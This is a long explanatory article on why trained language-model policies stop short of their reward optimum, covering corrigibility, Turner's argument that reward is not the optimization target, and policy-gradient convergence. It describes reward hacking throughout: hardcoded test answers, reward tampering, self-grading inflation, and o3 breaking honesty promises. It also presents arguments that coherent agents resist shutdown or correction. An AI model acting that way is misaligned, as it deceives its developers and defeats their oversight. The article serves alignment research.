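# Incomplete optimization: trained policies that stop short of the reward optimum

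## What it means for a trained policy to fall short of its reward optimum

Reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning model by scoring what it does. A scoring rule gives each of the model's attempts a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, a much larger stage in which the model learns to predict text. In principle, training could continue until no other model could earn a higher average reward, but developers almost never take a large model that far. The resulting model is under-optimized, meaning that reward has shaped its behaviour but its average reward is still below the maximum.

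AI safety researchers care about this state because many of their older arguments concern ideal agents, which pursue the same goal in every situation. A trained model might resemble such an agent, or it might be closer to a collection of habits that happen to score well. It might also start as a collection of habits and come to resemble an ideal agent as training goes on.

### A coding model and its reward

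Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives a small example that contains all the basic concepts. A prompt asks the model for a Python function, fib(n), that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three unit tests (automatic checks of a program's output) then verify that fib(0) returns 0, fib(1) returns 1 and fib(10) returns 55. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise.

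The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt, and the action is the whole program the model writes. Because the model samples its answers, it can write a correct program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. Its expected reward on this task is therefore the probability that its program passes.

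Policy gradient methods raise that probability in small steps. At its core the update has this shape:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, which training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives action *a* in situation *s*. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make *a* more likely. The factor Ψ measures how good the action was, and is commonly the reward minus the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt. If the model writes eight programs and two pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing program gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. The update makes the two successes somewhat more likely and the six failures somewhat less likely, and then the model writes eight more.

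This arithmetic doesn't depend on how a program passed. A function that computes Fibonacci numbers earns 1 whether it uses recursion or a loop. A function that contains only the numbers 0, 1 and 55 and returns whichever one the test expects also earns 1. This last function is an example of specification gaming, which means scoring well through an unintended solution without tampering with the reward signal.

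A reward optimum is a policy that no other policy beats on expected reward over the training tasks. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ and $J^*$ is the highest value any policy reaches, the shortfall is $J^* - J(\pi)$. On the Fibonacci task, $J^*$ is 1, so a model that passes a quarter of the time falls short by 0.75. This task has many optima, because any policy that only writes passing programs is one, whether those programs are recursive, looped, hardcoded or a mixture.

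So the reward optimum may not be what the developer wanted. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) formally distinguishes the true reward, which the developer cannot access, from the proxy used in training. From here on, "reward optimum" always means the optimum of the proxy. A policy that falls short of it may be worse at programming, or it may only have failed to find the trick with 0, 1 and 55.

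### Four causes of a shortfall

The cost of computing time limits the number of steps in a training run. Developers may also stop a run while reward is still rising, for example because the model has begun to get worse at something else. Penalties and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, work against maximizing reward throughout training. During exploration, the model also tries only some of the behaviours it could produce.

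Lambert reports that the training of Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model whose developers published the whole process, ended with a run of nearly four weeks on 220 processors. That is a lot of training by academic standards, but the budget still influenced when the run stopped.

Training longer can fix a shortfall caused by a short run, but not one caused by a penalty. The usual penalty is the KL penalty, with which training maximizes $J(\pi) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's and β sets the penalty's strength. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the starting model passes the Fibonacci tests 20 percent of the time and β is 1, the best policy under the penalty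 passes only about 40 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it passes more than 99.9 percent of the time. Developers therefore control the size of this shortfall through β, and many now set β to zero. Lambert explains that as runs for reasoning models grew longer and their rewards became harder to exploit, developers dropped the penalty to let the model explore further.

Limited exploration is perhaps the least obvious cause. In the example with eight programs, suppose that all eight fail. Every program then scores the average, 0, so the update is zero. The same happens when all eight pass, so developers often train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. A behaviour that the policy never samples can't gain probability through its own reward, even if it would earn more than anything the model does now. *The behavioral selection model for predicting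 AI motivations* (2025), an essay on which motivations training favours, gives this as a likely reason why many current models finish reinforcement learning without certain forms of cheating that would have earned more reward. For example, if a model never hardcodes the answers during training, training cannot teach it to. The essay offers this explanation as a judgement, not a measurement, but the mechanism follows from the update rule.

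Two policies can therefore fall equally far short of the reward optimum for different reasons. A model that passes 80 percent of the time after a short run may only need more steps, while a model with the same pass rate that was trained under a strong penalty may already have stopped changing.

### Why coherence matters

Coherence is the degree to which behaviour across situations fits the pursuit of one stable ranking of outcomes. Safety researchers care about it mainly because of an argument that a coherent agent will by default resist correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) make this argument in *Corrigibility*, where they call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, such as altering its goals or shutting it down.

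The argument starts from an agent that maximizes the expected value of a utility function *U*, which ranks outcomes numerically. For almost any *U*, the future scores higher by *U* if the agent keeps maximizing *U* than if somebody switches it off or gives it another goal. The agent then has a reason to prevent both, and possibly to deceive its programmers in the process. This holds even if the agent understands that the programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it judges that fact by *U* too. The problem arises only once an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or manipulating the people who could shut it down.

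Soares and colleagues consider a simple repair in which an agent receives a payoff for shutting down when the programmers press a button. If the payoff is too low, the agent gains by stopping them from pressing it, and if it is too high, the agent gains by provoking them to press it. Later, Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, constructs a safety layer for utility maximizers and proves, within a mathematical model of such agents, that it works in a large set of non-hostile universes. However, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent that maximizes it meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a broad class of decision problems.

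All of these results assume a maximizer, but a trained model may instead be a bundle of learned heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of behaviour that particular situations trigger, with no overall goal behind it. For example, the rule "when the prompt mentions Fibonacci, write a recursion" doesn't rank possible futures, so it gives the model no reason to avoid shutdown. The results would not apply to a model made entirely of such rules, but that model could still be unsafe. One of its rules might be "keep the process running until the tests pass", which could interfere with a shutdown without any plan behind it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly allows that some mixtures of narrow motivations would be harmless in use, while others would lead a model to seize power when the opportunity came.

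### Distance from the optimum and coherence are separate

The argument about correction applies to any agent with a stable ranking of outcomes, whether or not that ranking matches the reward. How far a policy is from the reward optimum is therefore a separate question from how coherent it is, although discussions of "more optimized" models often treat the two as one. The coding model can be near the optimum or far from it, and coherent or incoherent in either case.

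A version of the model could have a single fixed preference for short programs over long ones and apply it to every prompt. Asked for fib(n), it would write a one-line function that returns n, which is right for 0 and 1 but wrong for 10, and so earns no reward. This model is coherent, even though it is about as far from the reward optimum as a model can be. If it were also capable and autonomous enough, the argument of Soares and colleagues would apply to it in full, since more training would replace its preference.

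A coherent model can also score perfectly. It might aim to write programs that pass their tests and be skilled enough to succeed every time. It might be a reward-seeker, which chooses actions because it believes they lead to high reward. Or it might have an unrelated goal for the distant future and pass the tests because models that fail them do not get deployed. All three receive a training reward of 1, and their behavior would differ only in situations where passing tests, earning reward and getting deployed require different actions.

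A policy that is just a lookup table, storing one passing program for every training prompt, has an expected reward of 1 over the training tasks. It is therefore a reward optimum by definition, but it has no goal, and it returns nothing on a prompt outside the table. No large model works quite like this, but a less extreme version is easy to imagine. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the term "kludge" for a mixture of narrow motivations that together earn high reward, such as one for clean code, one for satisfying visible tests, and one for the tone that a grader likes. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, a handful of such motivations could be enough to reach the maximum.

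The remaining case is a half-trained model with inconsistent behavior, which is what people usually mean by "under-optimized." Such a model writes a recursive function for one prompt and copies the expected answers out of the test file for the next. On a long task it stops in the middle of a function. It passes perhaps a third of its tests, and no single ranking of outcomes explains its behavior.

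An ingenious enough observer can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of a goal, which complicates all four cases. The lookup table maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the outputs in the table and 0 to everything else. A footnote in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the same point about the paper's own definition of a motivation, which is loose enough to fit any AI. For coherence to be meaningful, an observer who infers the ranking from the model's choices in some situations should be able to predict its choices in others. By that standard the model that prefers short programs is coherent and the lookup table is not. Researchers have developed several formal measures of coherence, which do not all measure the same thing.

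### The claim under test

Under-optimization and incoherence are separate in principle, but training might still link them. The claim is that under-optimization preserves incoherence. On this view, a model leaves pretraining with many context-specific habits, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever ones happened to produce reward. A single update does not require the habits to be consistent with one another. Only pressure to score well in every context at once would make them consistent, and training stops before that happens.

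The claim that under-optimization keeps models incoherent could be wrong in two ways. Models might become coherent while reward is still far below the maximum, in which case stopping short would offer no protection. Or they might never become coherent, because a kludge can reach the maximum just as a single-minded agent can. Under-optimization would then not be the reason models stay incoherent, and developers could train for longer without making them coherent.

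Several kinds of evidence bear on which of these is right. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues on conceptual grounds that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and does not by itself install a desire for reward. The mathematics of policy gradients limits what an unfinished run can look like, and models of selection predict which motivations are increasingly favored as runs get longer. Controlled experiments can vary one cause of the shortfall at a time, by extending training, widening exploration or changing the penalties. To support the claim, they would have to show coherence rising along with reward, because a higher score alone is weak evidence. Direct measurements of coherence in trained models address that half of the question. Observations of frontier models after heavy reinforcement learning show what happens at a scale that no controlled experiment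 has matched, though several causes usually change at once.

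## The argument that reward is not the optimization target

Alex Turner wrote *Reward is not the optimization target* to challenge a belief he had held throughout his doctorate in reinforcement learning theory. The field's standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning how to act to maximize a numerical reward signal. Many safety researchers took this to mean that a sufficiently smart trained model would want reward, and would take control of the signal if it got the chance. They call that outcome wireheading, after experiments in which animals pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

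Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In the Fibonacci example, such a model would choose a recorded score of 1 with no program written over a correct program that the grader scored 0. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent can meet it without any internal representation of reward. Turner's main claim is that ordinary reinforcement learning won't, by default, produce such agents.

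He also argues that reward functions work as schedules for strengthening some behaviours and weakening others, and so should not be read as utility functions. His clearest example is reward shaping, in which developers give small rewards for partial progress because this speeds up learning, even though they don't value the partial progress in itself.

### Reward as a reinforcer

The argument starts from the policy gradient update, in which reward only scales the change to the weights. The network need not receive the reward as an input, and once training ends nobody has to compute it.

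Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment identifies the earlier thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. These might be the thoughts that friends are fun, that the shop is nearby, or that a cash register is a cue to take out one's wallet. None of them is about reward. If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and over many meals the person would come to care more about reward itself. Turner therefore accepts that an agent can come to optimize reward, but argues that reward strengthens thoughts about reward only in an agent that already has them.

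The first version of the essay overstated the mechanism by claiming that policy gradient methods reinforce whatever computations preceded the reward. Turner corrected this in November 2022. In general, an update makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and the weight changes need not involve the computation that produced the action. He still expects updates to build on what the network can already do, just as someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals.

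### The trash robot and the button

Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to strip it of its pleasant associations. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a cognition-updater button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens rules such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". Later the robot becomes smart enough to work out what the button does and considers pressing it. It can foresee that pressing the button would make it more likely to press it again, but this doesn't appeal to it because its training has only strengthened thoughts about trash.

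One could object that an early version of the robot might think "putting trash away leads to reward, so I'll do that", and that training would then strengthen this thought. Turner replies that a robot working in a blue room might equally think "putting trash away leads to the wall being blue", but nobody expects training to make it obsessed with blue walls. Anyone who singles out the thought about reward needs to explain why they expect the robot to have it.

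A harder case is a robot that bumps into the button early in training, while it is still trying things at random. Turner agrees that the update would then make it press the button again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it. This is a large concession, because the conclusion then depends on which actions the agent happens to try and on whether developers can control that.

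### Convergence theorems and exploration

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm reaches the reward optimum. Turner discusses value iteration, which keeps a table of estimated values for every possible state of the world. On each pass, it raises the value of any state from which the agent can reach a better one. If a state on the other side of the world carries an enormous reward, its value spreads through the table step by step until it reaches the agent's present location, and the agent heads for it. Turner says that if such a theorem applied to people, their learning process would force them to become drug addicts, however far away the drugs were.

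The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't show that a real agent will reach one, because they require the algorithm to take every state and action into account. An agent in the real world that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents explore only a little. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply "even in spirit".

Suppose the robot earns 1 for each piece of trash and would earn 10 for pressing the button, and that it presses the button by chance once in a million attempts. A training run of 10,000 attempts has a 99 percent chance of containing no press. Without a press, training produces a robot that puts trash away and earns 1, although the reward optimum is to press the button every time and earn 10. In a run of ten million attempts, at least one press would be almost certain if the rate of accidental presses held steady. The exploration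 argument therefore weakens as runs get longer, unless training lowers the chance of a press quickly enough to offset the extra attempts.

The argument also fails where every attempt passes through the reward channel. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes training language models that graded their own work and received the grade as reward. Because these models had to write a grade on every attempt, they didn't need a rare accident to discover high grades. Reward rose quickly to almost the maximum while accuracy stayed low, and the inflation was worst on ambiguous tasks such as summarization. In comparison models, reward and accuracy continued to move together. The paper's theory predicts this result whenever an agent can influence how its reward is measured, can keep doing so from round to round, and earns more that way than by honest work for a sustained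 period.

This experiment shows that policy gradients will find a corrupt route to reward when the route is easy to sample, but not that the models valued reward. A simple habit of writing a high grade would have scored just as well, and Turner's account would suggest that explanation.

### Selection and the evolution analogy

Probably the most common argument for expecting reward optimizers is that training selects for high reward, so it will produce agents that aim at it. Turner thinks the same reasoning would wrongly predict that humans aim at inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes that reach later generations. Evolution selected for this fitness, but humans mostly don't aim at it, so selecting for X doesn't in general produce something that optimizes X.

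He replies more concretely that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that reliably goes with reward. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. On the Fibonacci task, selecting for reward also selects for passing three tests. Selection therefore doesn't favour an agent that cares about reward over one that cares about a correlate of reward.

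The evolution analogy shows that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce agents that aim for it, but it is less useful for predicting what trained models will aim for. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so there was no desire for fitness for evolution to strengthen. A language model, however, has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Evolution is also unfinished and takes place in a changing environment, so humans may fail to maximize fitness either because selection never produces agents that do, or because it hasn't had time.

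Turner fully accepts the view that an agent optimizes for reward in only one case, AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable environment. AIXI is defined to maximize reward, and he agrees that it would take over its reward signal and kill anyone who might interfere. He denies that anything trained by reinforcement learning in the real world becomes more like AIXI as training continues.

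### The target of the algorithm and the target of the policy

Several critics replied that Turner had confused a training algorithm's optimization target with any target the resulting policy may have. Reward can be the algorithm's target without being the policy's. One critic compared Turner to somebody who learns that humans don't aim at genetic fitness and then tells biologists that evolution doesn't optimize for it either. On this view, the essay is right about policies but its title is misleading.

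The distinction removes some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Turner describes challenging Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio after a talk in which Bengio presented reinforcement learning as producing reward maximizers. A reader suggested that Bengio meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward. Turner was fairly sure Bengio meant that the trained policies themselves would maximize reward, even outside their training conditions.

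*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, is closer to the reader's interpretation. It describes training as a search through possible policies for one that maximizes expected reward, which is a statement about the algorithm. It adds that such training can go wrong if developers specify the wrong goal, or if the system learns a goal other than the one they specified. The second possibility is compatible with Turner's position.

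### Policies that learn to plan

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods. A model-free algorithm adjusts behaviour directly, without building a model of the environment to plan with. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that the claim fails even with this restriction, because a model-free algorithm can train a policy that plans.

His example uses a machine with two levers, one of which pays. A simple network with no inputs, trained by policy gradient, learns to pull the left lever. If someone then swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left, because it has only learned a habit. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can learn to detect swaps if it is trained the same way and given the history of its own rewards, but its training has to include swaps. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets nothing, and changes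 over, with no further change to its weights. In effect, it has learned to estimate the probability that the levers have switched and to act on that estimate.

This refutes any claim that policy gradients can only instil habits. It is less clear whether the second network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Its only task is to collect payouts, so it could never take the reward and leave the task undone. The example does show that varied training can turn a fixed habit into a policy that pursues the same end as circumstances change. The reverse can also happen. Gwern points out that planning takes a lot of computation, and that developers often compress a planner into a rule that needs less, such as "stay with this lever while it has been paying".

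AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for Go and chess, caused a sharper disagreement. It chooses moves by searching ahead, and a neural network estimates how good each resulting position is. Gwern argues that enough search corrects the network's errors, so the system converges on whatever wins. Programs of this type will give up territory when they are ahead, because only the win counts. Turner answers that the search uses the network's learned estimates and not the reward signal, so the whole system may be pursuing something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning. He would concede the point if the system's play came mostly from search over the signal itself. But in Go, winning always brings the reward and nothing else does, so AlphaZero's play can't show which of the two it pursues.

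Gwern also applies the objection to language models, which he considers model-based even before reinforcement learning. He thinks they do optimize reward and that this is why Anthropic's Claude models cheat on coding tests. The researcher Olli Järviniemi took a middle position. He praised the essay in a review, withdrew the review, and later reinstated it with a clarification. He wrote that it is not true by definition that models will care about reward, but he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and he cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests as a real case.

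### Turner's restatement

By 2025 people were regularly asking Turner whether such cheating had refuted him. He answered that December by distinguishing two behaviours that a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues had both called "reward hacking". In reward optimization, an AI tries to raise the numerical signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. The other behaviour is specification gaming, such as hardcoding the Fibonacci answers. Turner holds that developers have seen almost nothing but specification gaming, and that his essay was only about reward optimization. He admits that he had drafted a post granting a partial error before he remembered what the essay was about.

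His direct evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which a model was led step by step towards tampering with its own reward function but did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

The split is clear only at the extremes. One commenter raised the case of a model that was told to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer to report zero. This is reward optimization if the timer counts as part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the timer is an instrument whose reading goes into the reward function, like a camera. Another commenter thought that OpenAI's o3 already "wants" to solve the task in some weak sense, where "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended. Such a model could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a pure reward optimizer, even if it never tampers with the reward signal.

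Turner also withdrew one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it appeared early in training, when the agent wouldn't yet know what reward was. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. He had been picturing a robot trained from scratch. A language model already knows what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may be present from the first update, and reward can strengthen them. The original essay had noted that he hadn't analysed the effect of pretraining.

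That is one of three reasons he gives for thinking direct reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. Another is that pretraining text is full of the idea that smart AIs always pursue their reward, and a model that comes to see itself as a smart AI may act accordingly. The third is that he now thinks alignment is easier than he had believed, so it would probably be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

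### The two predictions

Turner nevertheless predicts that reinforcement learning will not "spontaneously" turn a system into a reward optimizer, and he set down criteria for being wrong. The first prediction fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication demonstrates a system that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it picks a higher reward signal without the task over the task without a higher signal, more than 70 percent of the time and across diverse tasks.
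- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward and without fine-tuning on demonstrations of reward maximization.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever process assigns the reward.

The second prediction concerns the cause. It fails only if the first has failed and at least one of three other things happens: researchers reproduce the behaviour in a model that never read anything about AI, they find that it persists after they reliably remove the stereotype of the misbehaving AI, or a credible analysis traces it to the dynamics of reinforcement learning alone.

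The third condition makes the first prediction narrower than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. An agent that always chose reward over the task but never tampered with anything would fit the definition without contradicting the prediction. Turner noted in the same piece that no experiment had tested for reward optimizers that don't tamper, because researchers had no reliable way to find out why a model acts as it does. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from its training data, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

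Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues published such a test in July 2026, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what models believed about their graders and observed whether behaviour followed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. A model that serves its users should follow the users' preference in both cases. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it correctly identified that authority.

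They then applied it to saved intermediate versions of o3, from a training run focused on capabilities and without safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Over the run, the model's behaviour came to depend much more on which grader the documents described.

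By October 2026 neither of Turner's predictions appears to have failed, and this result doesn't meet his conditions. The 87 percent figure comes from a single environment, where the model gave up a promise in order to keep the task, whereas Turner asks about giving up the task. The coding-style tests don't involve that choice either, since the program gets written in both styles. The closest case is a transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration. In it, a user asks for an odd number, a block of metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones, and a late version of o3 sets the user's request aside. Their tests also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means. The condition about ordinary training comes closest to being met, because the invented documents described what the grader rewards and never how a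 model should respond.

Still, the result goes against the spirit of Turner's forecast. It is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model pay more attention to the source of its reward without anyone asking for it. Readers who took the 2022 essay to mean that trained models would ignore their graders were wrong about these versions of o3.

### What the argument implies about coherence

Turner denies that the policy will aim at reward, but not that it will have an aim, and parts of his reasoning require one. In answering the selection argument, he describes agents that "intelligently optimize" for putting trash away. Their trash-related computations are active in a broad range of situations and steer them towards futures with the trash put away, so these agents are coherent.

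Turner's most general reason for expecting agents not to press the reward button is that they would protect their current goals. An intelligent agent that cares about putting away trash can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about button-pressing instead. Less trash would then get put away, so it refuses. Turner thinks this reasoning holds for most goals an agent might have. The same reasoning leads the agent that Soares and colleagues describe to resist correction, so an agent that avoids wireheading for this reason is also hard to correct. Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop the argument, remarked that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent updates it wouldn't endorse.

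A robot made only of rules like "if there is trash, grab it" also leaves the button alone, but only because none of its rules involves buttons. This protection is weak, because if the robot presses the button once by accident, nothing in it resists the resulting update. The essay thus describes a trained agent as a bundle of habits early on and as goal-directed later, and its argument that the agent won't optimize reward is stronger for the later stage. Turner doesn't suggest that unfinished training keeps an agent in the early stage.

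He does mention one way more training could lead a model to pursue reward coherently. If the tasks are varied, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thinking about reward could help on all of them and be reinforced by each, while a skill specific to one task is reinforced only by that task. He adds, however, that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Højmark and colleagues give the first point more weight. They expect further reinforcement learning to make models track their graders more, because this general strategy scores well in many environments. But they treat this tendency as depending on the setting as well as the model. A model may please users by habit in ordinary chat and reason about graders only on agentic tasks that resemble its training. It would then pursue reward coherently on those tasks but not in chat.

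Turner has since become less attached to the goal-directed picture. In a later retrospective he wrote that he doesn't expect policy networks to be agents in their own right. He thinks the most consequential systems will probably be language models with tools and surrounding software, where the model itself is more like a tool. He is predicting less coherence because of how developers build these systems, not because training stops early.

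### What would hold at full convergence

Even if training continued until the robot reached the reward optimum on its training tasks, the claim that reward is not a goal by definition would still hold, as the lookup table shows. The argument about correlates would also hold, provided that reward and its correlates always occurred together during training. An agent that wants trash in cans, one that wants the button pressed and one that wants reward would all earn the same reward, so further training on the same tasks couldn't favor one of them. Which one emerged would depend on the starting model and what it happened to learn first.

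The exploration argument would fail if the robot could reach the button during training and pressing it gave a reward of 10, compared with 1 for trash, because every reward-optimal policy would then press the button. Even then, the robot might have learned only to press a button in front of it, and might ignore one in the next room. It would have reached the reward optimum and its choices in training would look like a reward optimizer's, but it might not pursue reward anywhere else. So Turner needs limited exploration to predict that agents won't tamper with reward, but not for the weaker claim that tampering need not come from a general desire for reward.

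The argument from goal protection is unusual because it attributes the shortfall in reward to the policy's competent pursuit of a stable goal. A robot that cares about trash and understands what the button does will avoid pressing it, so training never reinforces a press, and reward stays at 1 when it could be 10. Developers who saw only the shortfall might mistake the robot for an immature bundle of habits, and the usual remedy of more training wouldn't help unless they could make the robot explore.

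## What the mathematics of policy gradients says about stopping short

The convergence theorems that Turner set aside concern value iteration. Related theorems cover policy gradient methods, which developers use to train language models. They describe where training converges if it never stops, and some also describe how long it takes. Most apply only to small, idealized problems, and the smallest useful one has two actions.

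### Two actions

Suppose the Fibonacci model could write only two programs, one that passes the tests and earns a reward of 1 and one that fails and earns 0. The policy stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each program. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The probability *p* of the passing program depends only on *z*, its logit minus the failing program's logit, and equals $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The model passes half the time when *z* is 0 and about one time in a hundred when *z* is −4.6. The expected reward is *p*, so the shortfall from the optimum is 1 − *p*.

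Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for policies of this kind. Each logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times the amount by which its reward beats the policy's average. The passing program's logit therefore rises at the rate $p(1-p)$, and the failing program's logit falls at the same rate. So *z* grows at $2p(1-p)$. Since *p* changes by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of *z*,

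$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here *t* is the learning rate multiplied by the number of training steps, so at the learning rate of 0.4 that Mei and colleagues use, 100 units of *t* are 250 steps. The equation has an exact solution, $t = z + \sinh z$, where *t* is zero when the policy is a coin flip and negative before that.

A policy that starts at *p* = 0.01 takes about 54 units of time to reach 0.5. Starting from 0.001 takes 506 units, and starting from one in a million takes about 500,000. For a small starting probability $p_0$, the time is roughly $1/(2p_0)$ units. The probability barely changes for most of that time. Starting from 0.01, it reaches only 0.16 after 50 units, then 0.89 ten units later.

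The second half of the curve mirrors the first, so going from 0.5 to 0.99 takes another 54 units, and reaching 0.999 takes 506. Late in training the shortfall is about 1/(2*t*), where *t* is the training time since *p* = 0.5, so halving the shortfall requires doubling *t*. A developer who looks only at the reward curve sees nearly the same flat line at *p* = 0.001, where training has barely begun, as at *p* = 0.999, where it is nearly over.

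### What the theorems guarantee

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that plain policy gradient with a softmax policy converges to an optimal policy as training time goes to infinity. The result covers problems with many states (situations) in which each action can affect which state comes next. An optimal policy here earns the most reward from every state at once, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines it. This is stricter than the "reward optimum", which requires only the highest average reward.

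The proof requires a small enough learning rate and exact gradients, which average over every possible action in proportion to its probability. It also requires that every state have some chance of being a starting point and that the policy have a separate logit for every action in every state.

Mei and colleagues then proved that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, and that plain policy gradient can't do better, apart from constant factors. The shortfall in the two-action example shrinks at the same rate. But the constant in their upper bound is $1/c^2$, where *c* is the lowest probability the best action has at any point in the run, and *c* can be tiny.

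They illustrate this with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5, 1 and 94 percent is close to optimal after 100 steps. Another starts with 1, 5 and 94 percent. At first, the second-best action's logit grows more than four times as fast as the best one's, because that action starts out five times as likely and is worth nearly as much. The policy settles on the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. During that time it earns about 0.9, and the gradient toward the best action is very small because that action is rare and only slightly better. A developer who stopped the run there would have an under-optimized model that takes the second-best action almost every time.

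With many states, convergence can take impractically long. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem with at most three actions per state in which the number of steps grows faster than exponentially with the length of the planning horizon, even with exact gradients, training that covers every state and a policy that starts out choosing uniformly at random. The problem contains a chain of key states, and each takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed to learn the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places further along take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to delayed rewards and to how choices in different states affect each other. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient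 Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) offers the intuition that the method stalls when the optimal action's probability is close to zero, which is also why the two-action policy starts slowly.

Li and colleagues designed their problem to be hard, so it doesn't show that ordinary training runs behave this way. It does show that a method guaranteed to converge in the limit can still fall short of the optimum by any amount after a realistic amount of training.

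### How much depends on the update rule

The slow start comes from the update rule, not from reinforcement learning in general. In plain policy gradient, an action's logit moves in proportion to the action's own probability, so the policy learns rare actions slowly. Natural policy gradient, a variant that Li and colleagues describe as the basis of several mainstream algorithms, removes that factor. Under the update as Agarwal and colleagues write it, *z* in the two-action example rises at a constant rate of 1 per unit, so the better action's probability goes from one in a million to one half in about 14 units.

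Developers of reasoning models often use a third rule, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same prompt and divides the update by the standard deviation of their rewards. With pass/fail rewards, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If we ignore a further adjustment for answer length, *z* rises at a rate of $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and climbing from a small starting probability $p_0$ takes a time of about $1/\sqrt{p_0}$.

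| Starting probability | Plain policy gradient | GRPO's scaling | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 32 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 500,000 | 1,000 | 14 |

The table gives the units of training needed to reach *p* = 0.5 with exact gradients. A unit is again the learning rate times the number of steps. A learning rate that is safe for one rule may be too large for another, so how each column grows from top to bottom matters most. The same amount of computing can therefore leave one policy near its starting point and another near the optimum, so the number of training steps is a poor guide to how optimized a model is.

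### When training has to sample

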